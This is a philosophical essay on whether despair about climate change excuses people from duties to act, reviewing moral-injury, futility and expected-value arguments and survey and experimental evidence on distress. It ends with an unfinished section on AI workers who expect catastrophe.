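Dout and Obst could avoid the circle by appealing to the harm that emissions might do, which their listener did not deny. If a factory owner pours solvent into a river, we don't let him continue just because he finds it depressing to think about the villages downstream. What he is doing to the villagers is wrong regardless of how he feels about it.

This reply works best for the duty to cut one's own emissions, but Dout and Obst care more about other duties. They doubt that small personal cuts make much difference, although they note that some philosophers disagree. They suggest that someone who has decided that catastrophe is inevitable, and now cares only about not contributing to it herself, may be acting in despair.

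Their argument also counts against fewer people than it first seems to. Imagine a nurse who can't bear to think about the climate but spends two evenings a week campaigning for better housing. She fights for justice, so she isn't living in despair as they define it. Dout and Obst partly concede this, saying that people may have to act in hope for a more just future in general rather than for the climate in particular. They add that they are writing for people who care most about the climate, and that climate change is connected to so many other injustices that action on those is also action on climate.

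This last claim supports the nurse's position more than theirs. If her housing campaign is climate action, she is already doing her part without thinking about the climate. The reply then works against someone who has withdrawn from every cause, but not against someone who has chosen one she can bear.

### Moral injury and repair

In another reply to the argument from despair, Jasmine Tremblay D'Ettorre agrees with Dout and Obst that the inaction is wrong, but thinks they have misunderstood the person who defends it. She thinks this person is suffering from a moral injury and is trying, unsuccessfully, to look after herself by refusing to think about the climate.

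"Moral injury" originally meant a kind of trauma in soldiers. It now also covers the suffering of people who commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn about an accepted injustice that violates their deepest values. Zevallos Labarthe and Marks (2024), in *When they’re saying what is completely opposite to what you morally believe*, apply the idea to young people in the United Kingdom and attribute their moral injury to what authorities and other powerful bodies do and fail to do about climate change. The concept is still unsettled. Moon (2026), in *Moral orienting systems*, proposes treating it as a kind of disorientation.

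Tremblay D'Ettorre takes her account of how the injury works from the psychologist Carol Gilligan. A girl learns that people are wrecking the climate and feels sure this is wrong, but everyone around her carries on as usual. She begins to suspect that her own values make no sense, and she stops listening to them. This brings some relief, but she becomes less able to care for herself or anyone else. Tremblay D'Ettorre therefore objects when Dout and Obst describe their despairing person as someone who cares deeply. The person may want climate justice very much, but caring also involves paying attention and responding.

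Tremblay D'Ettorre does not rule out blame, but thinks it is less useful than repair, because people have limited control over their despair. Repair starts with humility about what one knows. Someone who is certain that the world is beyond saving is claiming to be an expert on the future, and she could direct some of her scepticism at that claim. She also needs other people, since others are struggling too. She may stop reading the news for a while when it becomes too much, so long as she doesn't turn away for good. Tremblay D'Ettorre admits that this is very demanding, but argues that it is not too demanding, because a life cut off from one's own values is harder.

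Tremblay D'Ettorre returns to the strategy that Dout and Obst set aside. They argued that the despairing person has no right to the life she is protecting, whereas Tremblay D'Ettorre argues that she would live better without it. If that is true, doing her duty requires her to give up much less than she thinks.

Acting may not relieve distress. As far as Daniel can tell, never thinking about the floods hurts less than ruminating for three hours after each visit to the river gauge. Tremblay D'Ettorre can reply that some of the damage is hidden, but her evidence is mainly her own experience and Gilligan's theory, and other people may be different. Surveys and experiments can test whether acting relieves distress, which a philosophical account of injury can't show.

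According to *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, the philosopher John Nolt holds that despair is a form of suffering we have a duty to avoid. This view doesn't help defend the duty to keep working, because Daniel could agree with it and say that he avoids despair by never looking at the river.

The best defence of Tremblay D'Ettorre is to drop the claim that engagement hurts less. *Moral Morale* (2026), a conference paper, distinguishes moral injury as a feeling from moral injury as diminished agency. Daniel may have little of the feeling and still have lost much of his ability to act on what matters to him. Getting that ability back might be worth three bad hours a week, just as painful exercises can be worth doing for a damaged knee. He could answer that he would rather avoid the bad hours. But he also says that he cares about the town, so he would find it hard to explain why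 he doesn't mind being unable to help it.

Another difficulty is that repair takes effort and attention, so an injured person can say that repair is too demanding as well. Tremblay D'Ettorre answers this better, because on her account other people share the work. A neighbour can ask Daniel to help carry sandbags without mentioning the forecast. Stockdale (2021) argues in *Hope, Solidarity, and Justice* that hope can arise from solidarity in the pursuit of justice, which suggests that Daniel needn't feel hopeful before he joins in.

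Gilligan also thinks that an unjust society injures all its members. In that case Ruth, who thinks about the floods every day, has a moral injury too, so the injury alone can't explain why Daniel stays at home. It may explain why he is tempted to stay at home, but he is still responsible for giving in.

Tremblay D'Ettorre accepts that corruption and injury can occur together, and a speaker who hears that emissions are "just too depressing" usually can't tell which one explains the response. A sensible first step would be to invite the listener to do something small with other people. An injured person might be glad of the offer. If the listener repeatedly turns down easy invitations but has plenty of energy for everything else, corruption becomes the more likely explanation.

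### People who are clinically ill

Dout and Obst say in a note that they are not addressing people who cannot act because of clinical depression or another mental illness. This exclusion is humane, but it weakens the argument they are answering, because part of their evidence that the burden is heavy concerned depression and post-traumatic stress. The burden on everyone else is probably lighter, so it is harder to believe that it was ever too much to ask.

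They don't discuss what people who are ill still owe. Suppose the treasurer of a river-cleaning group becomes severely depressed and can't open the bank's letters. If she really can't, she has no duty to open them for now. If she could, but only by making herself much worse, she almost certainly has no duty either. Milona and Stockdale point out that despair has long been associated with suicidal and other self-destructive behaviour, and that risk is much more serious than a miserable evening. Her treatment comes first. If she can, she should tell somebody she has stopped, so that they can take over the account. If she can't do even that, the others should have noticed, and they have no reason to blame her.

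Tremblay D'Ettorre's approach suits the treasurer better than an accusation of corruption would, but joining a campaign does not treat depression. A friend who sees only a moral injury might take her to a campaign meeting when she needs to see a doctor.

It can also be hard to tell despair from depression, especially for the person who is depressed. She may mistake her symptoms for laziness and agree with anyone who accuses her of making excuses. If the others excuse a healthy treasurer by mistake, somebody else has to pay the bills for a month, but pressing a sick one to work could do her serious harm. So if she says she can't do the work, they should believe her at first and ask again when she is better.

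## Whether futility, not pain, does the work

Someone who finds a cause too depressing to think about may also believe that nothing she does will help it. Because the pain and the belief tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which is supposed to release her from her duties. The futility argument relies only on the belief. It holds that, however she feels, she has no duty to act because acting would make no difference.

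Two invented cases separate futility from pain. In the first, a planning committee has approved a coal mine and disbanded, but an online petition against the mine is still open. Signing takes ten seconds and upsets nobody. In the second, a retired engineer has photographs of cracks in a dam. She despairs about the valley below it, and studying the photographs for a week will make her miserable, but her report would persuade the council to move a school out of the water's path.

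Whether the act does any good decides both the petition case and the engineer's. Hardly anyone would say there is a duty to sign the petition, although signing is painless, and most people would say the engineer ought to write the report, although it hurts. Pain matters more when the act has only a small chance of doing good. If the council would probably throw the report away unread, a wretched week might be too much to ask of her, though an hour of mild discomfort might not be. This fits York's reasons-based complaint, since a small benefit justifies only a small sacrifice.

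A person can tell whether she is relying on pain or futility by asking whether she would act if it didn't hurt, and whether she would act if she knew it would work. If the engineer would gladly endure the week for a council that listened, her objection is futility. Evidence about the council can answer that objection, but not the objection that the work makes her miserable. Futility also excuses more people than pain does, because if the petition is useless, even someone who enjoys signing petitions has no duty to sign it.

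### Whether one person's emissions matter

McKinnon, in *Climate Change* (2014), rejects two judgements that lead people to give up on cutting their emissions. The first, about efficacy, is that nothing I might do will make a difference. The second, about ability, is that I am unable to make a difference. These are distinct, because a smoker may know that quitting would lengthen her life and still think that she can't quit.

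McKinnon uses "despair" to mean losing hope because one judges a goal impossible or extremely unlikely. In a note, she distinguishes her view from that of Nolt, who counts despair as a form of suffering. Her "despair" is therefore closer to pessimism than to anguish, and she is testing the futility argument.

She first argues that the judgement about efficacy leads to a contradiction. Suppose turning up my thermostat today contributes nothing to climate change. Then turning it up yesterday contributed nothing either, and neither did anyone else's thermostat or any other single act in history. But human acts have changed the climate, so some of them must have contributed.

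McKinnon acknowledges that informed people rarely believe their emissions have no effect at all. They believe instead that no single act makes climate change perceptibly worse. She answers with Shelly Kagan's case of a torture machine with a thousand switches. With every switch off, the victim feels nothing, and with all of them on, he is in tremendous pain. Each switch adds so little current that he supposedly can't feel the difference. Kagan replies that no such machine is possible. If someone asks the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change somewhere, and at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. McKinnon concludes that at least one emission must likewise have made climate change perceptibly worse, and that any given person's emission could be one that does.

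She claims only that this is possible. But she also counts judging something extremely improbable as despair, so a man who thinks his emissions have a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering can accept her whole argument and still despair.

The size of the possible harm partly offsets the low chance of causing it. Suppose that only one of the thousand switches makes a difference the victim can feel, and that it takes him from no pain to agony. A torturer who doesn't know which switch it is has a one in a thousand chance of flipping it. If a hundred switches matter equally, his chance of flipping one of them is one in ten, but each adds only a hundredth of the agony. Either way, the expected harm of flipping one switch is a thousandth of the agony. If emissions work similarly, the man's low chance of making a difference doesn't show that his emissions are harmless, because the harm may be very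 large if they do matter. His expected harm is roughly his share of the total. That share is tiny for most people, but McKinnon notes that it is much larger for the very rich.

Her reply about ability relies on a definition from the philosopher David Estlund. A person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. On this definition, someone who can't bring herself to try may still be able to do it. Estlund imagines Bill asking whether he is exempt from the duty to be less selfish because he can't make himself care. He isn't, and neither are Nina and Kim, who are queuing behind him with the same question. The answer would be the same if every human being were in the queue, so the claim that cutting emissions goes against human nature doesn't excuse anyone from doing it.

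McKinnon excludes addiction and conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder from this reply. She also admits that nobody can tell whether a particular person's cuts would tend to make a difference, so she again concludes only that the person could have the ability and has no good grounds for denying it. Anyone who hopes to stop climate change alone should give up that hope.

These arguments don't address the pain itself. Dout and Obst's listener, who found emissions too depressing to think about, could agree with McKinnon about the thermostat, the switches and the queue and still object to the misery. McKinnon writes that she has removed only one source of support for giving up. She also doesn't try to prove that people have a duty to cut their emissions. She relies on wide agreement about that duty, even among people who disagree about the underlying theory.

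She thinks the mistaken judgements matter because hope helps people succeed. A climber is more likely to clear a crevasse if she believes she can. The comparison fits some parts of climate action better than others. Confidence may help someone keep to a plan to stop flying, but it doesn't change how much warming each flight causes.

### Whether justified despair releases anyone

Someone might accept that her actions make a difference and still think she is right to despair. Anh-Quân Nguyen defends this position in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*. He treats emotions as ways of representing the world, which may or may not fit the facts. Anger fits an injustice, and despair fits a situation in which people lack agency, meaning the power to intervene.

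Nguyen is willing to grant McKinnon that individual cuts may help, but he argues that climate change undermines agency in other ways. If he flies from Edinburgh to Berlin, the emissions may harm people on Pacific islands, perhaps generations from now, and he can't say whom or when. The scale of the problem makes it hard to weigh eating a slice of cheese against the many people whom heat may kill or displace. Because the effects are so scattered, people easily deceive themselves about what they are doing, and governments and other institutions are also inadequate to the task.

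The scattering of effects is the weakest of these reasons. A blood donor doesn't know who will receive her blood, or when, but she has no cause to despair of helping anyone. The failure of institutions is a better reason. A person who cuts her own emissions while her government approves new oil fields has some power over the outcome, but much less than the problem requires. McKinnon could reply that despair is still an exaggeration here, since it represents the situation as impossible to change when it is only very hard to change. The disagreement is partly about how closely an emotion must match the facts to count as fitting.

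Even if Nguyen is right, a duty doesn't become smaller because despair about it is fitting, and he doesn't argue that it does. When a man's wife dies, his grief fits his loss, but he still has to feed their children. His friends will probably expect less of him for a few weeks. They would do the same if he had been told by mistake that she was dead, even though his grief would not then fit the facts, so their expectations depend on how badly off he is and not on whether his grief is fitting.

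Whether despair is justified can still matter indirectly. If a person's despair is mistaken, she may be able to avoid the pain easily by correcting it, so the pain counts for less against her duty. If it is justified, getting rid of it means losing an accurate view of her situation. Nguyen takes up Amia Srinivasan's idea of affective injustice, in which people who already suffer an injustice must also choose between responding to it aptly and doing what would improve it. In one of his examples, a climate scientist who has warned world leaders for years grows desperate, but they will discount her data if she sounds desperate. He thinks putting her in this position is unfair. Justified despair may therefore give her a somewhat better complaint about the burden of her work, though in his example she keeps presenting the data.

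In *The Value of Climate Despair*, Menges and Altehenger (2025) defend despair for different reasons. They set aside despair about one's own powerlessness, which is McKinnon's subject, and discuss despair about the harm itself and humanity's failure to stop it. One of their examples is a woman from Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, who fears that rising seas will force her to leave. Her despair is a way of fully taking in how bad the loss would be, as grief is when a friend dies. It also shows her and other people what she cares about.

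Menges and Altehenger tentatively suggest that despair can give people a break in which to think. They infer this from psychologists' findings that sad people deliberate for longer and rely less on stereotypes, and they call their reasoning armchair thinking that draws on empirical work. The inference is uncertain because despair is more intense than ordinary sadness, but they reply that even severe pain usually eases enough to leave room for reflection.

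A useful break might postpone some duties. A campaigner who has sent the same leaflet to the same voters for six years could reasonably stop for a month to work out why nobody reads it. But the break is valuable because of what she does with it, so this reason no longer applies if she never returns. It also applies only to work that can wait, so a lifeguard who needs to rethink his career has to do it after his shift.

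Menges and Altehenger do not claim that anyone ought to feel despair, or that it is the best response overall. They compare it to a vaccination, which can be worth having even if it causes a fever. They also say that a person may have stronger reasons to overcome her despair, for example when it stops her from doing something important. In the argument from despair, the despair is instead a reason to drop the important thing.

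### Duties towards goals that nobody can reach

So far the futility argument has failed because people's actions may help after all, but sometimes they can't. Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, imagine that a repressive regime will stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours. Nothing can save her, and everyone knows it. The regime wants to demonstrate its independence, and will kill her at once if anyone tries to free her. Yet it may seem wrong to give up on her, and right to protest, lobby governments and appeal to the regime's leaders.

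This appears to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Southwood and Wiens avoid the conflict by distinguishing a duty to achieve a goal from a duty to pursue it. People might have a duty to act for the sake of saving the woman even though nobody has a duty to save her.

They find it surprisingly hard to say what that involves. It can't be a duty to try, because trying means intending to give oneself some chance of success, and it is irrational to intend that when one knows there is none. Nor can it be a duty to get as close as possible, because no available outcome is close to saving her life, and a person can settle for second best after giving up on the original goal. A duty to do one's part usually depends on other people doing theirs. If the painter has walked off the job, his colleague has no reason to go on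 mixing paint. The last possibility is a duty to change the circumstances until the goal becomes achievable, as someone might look for a better-paid job so she can give more to charity. But nobody can change the woman's circumstances in twelve hours.

Southwood and Wiens propose a duty to devote oneself to the goal. A person who does this values the goal, acts because of its value, and does things that would help to achieve it if conditions were favourable, even if she knows they will achieve nothing in actual conditions. She does them to honour something, in this case the woman's status as a person. Southwood and Wiens think that a vigil or a supportive message online would not fully honour the woman, because neither would help to free her even if freeing her were possible.

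If Southwood and Wiens are right, the futility argument is invalid, because a person can have a duty to do something that makes no difference to the outcome. However, their conclusion covers few cases. When the point of an action is to bring about something good, they think the duty is to bring about as much of it as one can. A campaigner who can't end factory farming should reduce the suffering of animals, and has no separate duty to promote that good by devoting herself to ending factory farming. Sometimes devotion is also the wrong response. Someone who has carelessly missed the last flight to a friend's wedding in New Zealand should make amends rather than keep trying to attend. Southwood and Wiens also think people ought to reduce racial discrimination when insisting on its complete abolition would get in the way of reducing it, although they may owe an explanation to those who still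 suffer from it.

The stoning case itself is open to doubt. In real life, protests that fail to save one prisoner may make a regime hesitate over the next, and it is hard to ignore that possibility when judging the case. If the protests could not help anyone, now or later, some people would think a vigil honoured the woman just as well as a letter to a minister who was certain to ignore it.

Pain also matters here, because Southwood and Wiens accept in a note that duties to honour someone, like any others, do not bind when they are unduly burdensome. They still think honouring someone can require substantial sacrifices. So a person may have to write the useless letter if it takes an afternoon, but not if it would leave her unable to sleep for a month. Pain and futility together may release her from the duty when neither would alone.

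Most causes are not hopeless in this strict sense. Keeping warming below 1.5°C, for example, is very unlikely, but Tremblay D'Ettorre thinks people can still have a duty to pursue it. If people went on using existing power stations, vehicles and other equipment as usual, these alone would use up more than the remaining carbon budget for that limit.

One of her reasons for accepting such duties, taken from Brian Berkey, is especially strong. Some climate goals are infeasible largely because powerful people refuse to do what those goals require. If infeasible goals could not be duties, these people could escape their duties by refusing firmly enough. They would be like Bill in Estlund's queue, except that they would be creating their own exemption rather than just asking for one.

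This reason works less well for everyone else, since a schoolteacher did not make the goal infeasible and can't make it feasible. Tremblay D'Ettorre discusses the philosopher Anca Gheaus's proposal that people in this position can have a duty to make the goal more feasible for those who come later. Wiens denies that anyone has a duty to bring about what is infeasible, though he accepts that a situation can be unjust even when nobody can put it right, and that people may have reason to find out what is possible. The practical difference is small for the schoolteacher, who would probably support the same bus routes and write to the same minister whether she was pursuing 1.5°C or only the lowest temperature still achievable.

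### What pessimism does to the value of reducing a risk

When success is unlikely but possible, the futility argument depends on how much good an action can be expected to do. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that pessimism can lower the value of reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. His result is the most precise support for the futility argument.

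In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each century carries the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave the later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only *v*, one century's worth of value, because the same risk returns in every later century.

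Because the risk *r* has disappeared from the result, pessimism makes no difference if a project removes a given fraction of the risk, such as a tenth, however large the risk is. It does make a difference if the project lowers the risk by a fixed amount. An absolute cut of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, is a tenth of the risk when *r* is 0.01, so it gains 0.1*v*. When *r* is 0.2, the same cut is only a two-hundredth of the risk, so it gains 0.005*v*. The pessimist gets a twentieth of the benefit because she expects the future she is protecting to be worth only 4*v*, compared with 99*v* at the lower risk.

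All this assumes that the risk stays constant. Suppose the risk is 0.2 this century, but falls to 0.001 in every later century if humanity survives. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and the absolute cut of 0.001 gains *v*, which is 200 times as much as before. The danger in later centuries is what lowers the value of a fixed cut. The model therefore doesn't support someone who despairs only because the next few decades look terrible, and she may even have more reason to act if she thinks that things will be safer afterwards.

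The gain also stays positive unless doom is certain, provided a century of human life is worth having and the project lowers the risk. For the pessimist, who puts the risk at 0.2, the gain is worth half a percent of a century, or about six months of life for all of humanity. Few individuals could achieve that much. But if one person's work achieves a billionth of it, and eight billion people are alive throughout each century, her expected contribution is still about four years of human life, compared with about eighty at a risk of 0.01.

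These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in risk, but they show why a low chance of success doesn't by itself make an action futile. Four years of somebody's life would justify quite a lot of misery. If her efforts would do more good elsewhere, for example by paying for malaria treatment, pessimism about the long-term future could be a reason to change causes, but not to do nothing, unless she had also found every other cause useless or too painful.

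## What surveys and experiments show about distress and action

A person who refuses to act because acting would make her miserable might be wrong about how she would feel. The argument from despair depends on three psychological claims: that thinking about the problem causes serious distress, that even small actions trigger it, and that avoiding the subject relieves it. If small actions cause no distress, recycling is as easy as it looks. If avoidance brings no relief, people who refuse to act will be just as miserable as people who act, so acting adds no burden. Dout and Obst chose not to argue about the psychology. Researchers have studied climate distress extensively, mostly in young people, but there is much less evidence on whether small actions trigger it or avoidance relieves it.

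### How common the distress is

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), the survey that Dout and Obst cite, covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Finland, India and Nigeria. Participants did not know the topic before they started, so people who were already worried should not be overrepresented. In the sample, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. When asked which of 14 emotions climate change made them feel, 67% reported fear, 44% despair and 31% optimism.

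Few surveys ask about despair by name, so the 44% is useful. But people could only answer yes, no or "prefer not to say". Someone who briefly despairs during the news and someone who lies awake every night would both have said yes. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how severe the distress was, and they didn't measure anyone's mental health.

Their figures also support the distinction between despair and pessimism. In Portugal, 62% thought that humanity was doomed but only 37% felt despair, whereas in Finland 43% thought humanity was doomed and 49% felt despair. The word for despair may be stronger in one language than in another, which may explain some of this difference.

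The results of such surveys depend heavily on the question. In *Canadian adolescents' perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health*, 36% of respondents thought climate change was affecting their mental health, compared with almost 78% in an earlier survey of people aged 16 to 25. Researchers also use terms such as "climate worry", "climate anxiety" and "climate distress" inconsistently, according to *Scoping review*, an overview of research on young people.

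Most worried people don't seem to be incapacitated. *Hope and Fear*, a study of adolescents in California, cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of young American adults were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. So at least 47% were worried but didn't report this harm.

Climate change may also be a fairly small part of what troubles young people. *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* reports on a representative sample of 1,006 young adults in the Netherlands, whose median score was 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for general anxiety. However, a quarter of them scored 37 or more for climate anxiety.

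People who work on climate change might suffer more distress about it than others do. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, a survey of Chilean scholars whose work relates to climate change, 37% said they felt distressed about it "frequently" and 10% "every day". As with Ruth, we would need to know how much of this distress their work causes.

These surveys make it plausible that thinking about the climate seriously distresses some people. They don't support the assumption that everyone who is worried, or even everyone who reports despair, suffers too much to be morally required to think about it.

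### Whether people who act are more distressed

*Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in the United Kingdom with more climate anxiety were more likely both to change their own habits and to take part in activism. This is some evidence against the idea that climate distress usually stops people from acting. But anxious people often think the outcome is still open, so people in despair may behave differently.

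Activists sometimes have worse mental health. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that young adults who were more engaged in environmental activism worried more about the climate and scored lower on mental health, which the researchers had not expected. The finding doesn't show whether activism wore them down or whether unhappy and worried people were more likely to become activists.

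Schwartz and colleagues (2022) asked whether taking action weakens the link between climate anxiety and depression. The review *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat* reports that their sample was 284 American adults aged 18 to 35. *Adolescents' impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy* explains the two parts of the climate anxiety measure they used. Cognitive-emotional impairment includes losing sleep, having nightmares or crying because of climate change. Functional impairment includes being too concerned to finish one's work or have fun with friends.

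*Climate Change Impacts on Mental Health Will Lead to Increased Digitization* reports that cognitive-emotional impairment, such as losing sleep over the climate, was less closely tied to symptoms of depression among people who took more collective action. Individual action did not weaken the link.

It is encouraging that anxious people who campaign are less depressed than those who don't, but this doesn't show that campaigning protects them. Depressed people often lack the energy for meetings. If anxious people drop out of campaigns when they become depressed, those who remain will be less depressed than the rest, even if campaigning does nothing for them. The result for individual action gives no sign that recycling protects people from depression, but it doesn't show that recycling upsets them either.

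Studies that follow people over time can show whether concern or distress came first. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes a study in New Zealand in which people who were more concerned about climate change had a larger increase in psychological distress over the next year. This supports the claim that caring about the problem can cause distress, but it doesn't show whether acting on it causes more.

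### A year of activism and volunteering

In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in the United Kingdom. Of these, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers, and 90 were a comparison group from the general population. The researchers repeated the survey after six months and again after a year.

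The table shows how much higher or lower the activists and volunteers scored than the comparison group, after adjusting for starting scores and background. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes zero, the data don't clearly show a difference. Each measure has its own scale, so sizes can't be compared across rows.

| Measure | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
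| Well-being | +5.61 (4.10 to 7.12) | +2.24 (0.01 to 4.46) |
| General psychological distress | −3.74 (−7.12 to −0.38) | −1.14 (−6.22 to 3.94) |
| Distress about the climate | +5.38 (1.37 to 9.39) | −4.21 (−10.24 to 1.82) |
| Effect of climate feelings on daily life | −0.71 (−2.97 to 1.56) | −5.52 (−8.78 to −2.26) |

After six months, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about the climate than the comparison group, but they were less distressed in general and had higher well-being. This is a problem for the argument from despair, which is based only on the pain of thinking about the climate. If a burden is a loss of well-being, a person who is more upset about the climate but better off overall has not taken on a burden. She may be better off because she made friends or found that she likes organising.

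After a year, climate feelings interfered less with the daily lives of the activists and volunteers. Their distress about the climate had also fallen since the six-month mark, relative to the comparison group. It is less clear whether their distress had fallen below its starting level, because the range for that comparison includes zero.

The study can't show what happens when someone starts to act, because everyone in the action group was already involved when it began. People who had tried activism and found it unbearable would probably have left before the first survey. The activists and volunteers also had higher well-being than the comparison group at the start, so people who are doing well may find it easier to get involved. Only 127 of the 241 were still answering by the end. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to people who resembled those who had dropped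 out, but that can't fully correct the results if people stopped answering because they had burned out.

The rise in climate distress may not be typical. It came from the activists rather than the volunteers, and the six-month survey took place in the summer of the hottest year on record, when some British activists faced long prison sentences. Thompson and colleagues don't conclude that activists in general will feel worse after six months. A person who wants to help but dreads the distress might reasonably choose volunteer work, such as planting hedges, over activism such as blocking roads.

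Action was associated with more hope after six months, but people whose hope had risen tended to be more distressed about the climate at the end of the year than their involvement alone would predict. Though this estimate comes from only 74 people, it fits the view that hope and despair can coexist, perhaps because people who hope for more also have more to be upset about.

### What a gloomy message does

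Experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from effect, because they randomly assign who thinks about the problem. The largest, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some read an illustrated "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

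The gloomy text raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points compared with the control group. It did not reduce support for climate policies on average, but it lowered support among people who started with little or moderate belief in climate change.

The last test required more effort. Participants looked through pages of 60 numbers and picked out those whose first digit was even and second digit odd. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each completed page, up to eight. People who had read the gloomy text appeared to complete fewer pages than the control group.

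This result seems to fit the argument from despair, since people who had just been thinking about catastrophe would still post a link but did less work. However, three other messages also seemed to reduce tree planting, including a friendly appeal to work together. All four messages took a long time to get through, so some participants may have run out of patience, but some of the negative effects remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each message took. They suggest that dwelling on the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, participants did less because they doubted that the trees would help, and not necessarily because they were in pain.

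The tree-planting task is another climate action that takes hardly any thought about the climate, and half of the participants completed all eight pages.

Sharing, policy support and tree planting don't measure distress, but Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) looked at anxiety in a randomised trial of short videos, reported in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*. Thompson and colleagues summarise the results: climate content that gave viewers nothing to do reduced hope and increased anxiety, while messages about action were protective. "Protective" may mean only that these messages did less harm. Watching a video about action is also different from acting, so the trial doesn't show how Daniel would feel after checking the river gauge.

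### Small actions and avoidance

None of these studies measured how much distress a small climate action causes, so the claim that recycling or turning off a lamp is too painful relies on what people say about themselves.

Thompson and colleagues also held focus groups. The 15 participants from the general population often felt miserable or powerless about the climate, and one said it was "not a nice thing to think about". Yet most people in the study who took no part in collective action still took personal steps to live sustainably, and they tended to see small actions as a way to inspire others or contribute to something bigger. This evidence is very limited, but it doesn't suggest that small actions like carrying a canvas bag make people unhappy.

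When participants complained about small actions, they often made the futility argument, that the actions achieved too little. One pointed out that a local project does very little compared with a big oil company. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* reports a similar doubt among young people, 71.5% of whom did not believe that their actions were making a difference to climate change.

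Researchers could measure the distress directly. They might recruit people who despair about the climate and, on randomly chosen days, ask them to do one small thing for it, such as signing a petition. On the other days they would ask them to do an equally dull task unrelated to the climate, such as filling in a form for the dentist. Each evening, participants would record how long they had been distressed about the climate. The difference in that time between the two kinds of day would be the added burden of the small action.

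The evidence that avoidance relieves distress is also weak. *Children's Coping in Disasters* lists avoidance among the ways that children cope with distress about the climate, along with playing down the threat, looking for information and taking action. But the fact that children use avoidance doesn't show that it works, because people often keep up habits that don't help them, such as scratching a mosquito bite although it makes the itch worse. In Thompson and colleagues' focus groups, one person from the general population said that after a while they didn't think about the climate much. Others described feeling hopeless and disconnected, so keeping their distance had not obviously made them feel better.

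Avoidance may work best in small amounts. A young activist wrote in a journal for the same study about putting as much energy as possible into the cause and disconnecting from it completely the rest of the time. If this works, a despairing person can get some of the relief of forgetting without giving up her duties.

Even good evidence on these questions would leave room for exceptions. In the Australian study, participants' average score for climate distress barely changed over a year, from 18.77 to 18.19. But individual scores varied widely, and the averages would have been the same if half of the participants had gone up by five points and the other half had gone down by about six. So when a woman says that signing petitions ruins her week, neither the fact that most people feel fine nor the fact that 44% of young people feel despair can show whether she is right. She would learn more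 from a trial like Daniel's month with the river gauge, if she wrote down how long each petition upset her.

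## People who work on AI and expect a catastrophe

Some people who work on artificial intelligence think it may kill everyone, and their job is to think about that possibility. Dout and Obst wrote about the climate, and nobody seems to have published the same argument about AI, so this section adapts theirs. In the adapted version, a worker finds the prospect of an AI catastrophe so painful that she cannot have a duty to do anything that requires thinking about it.

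The kind of work a person does matters a great deal. Suppose Nadia tests AI systems for dangerous abilities at a charity, and Owen makes AI systems more powerful at a company. Both expect a catastrophe and are in despair. A danger may go unnoticed if Nadia stays in bed, but it may arrive slightly later if Owen does. Dout and Obst's argument concerns a listener who wanted to be released from helping, so it fits Nadia much better than Owen.

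Many jobs in AI both reduce risk and add to it. An engineer who stops a company's system from giving dangerous advice also makes the system easier to sell, and the company may spend the money on building a more powerful one.

### What surveys show about their beliefs

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which people can believe without expecting a catastrophe. Field also found that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

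People like Nadia and people like Owen seem to hold different views. Field's survey asked respondents whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, and people in industry averaged 3.57. But fewer than one in ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

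Field also cites a much larger survey of AI researchers, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. That figure is alarming, but someone who puts the chance at 11% still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

Field asked about beliefs, not distress, so we can't tell from the survey how many AI workers are in Nadia's position. Good survey evidence on distress or burnout in AI safety work is hard to find, and most of what we know about how these people feel comes from what they have written about themselves.

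### What they write about despair

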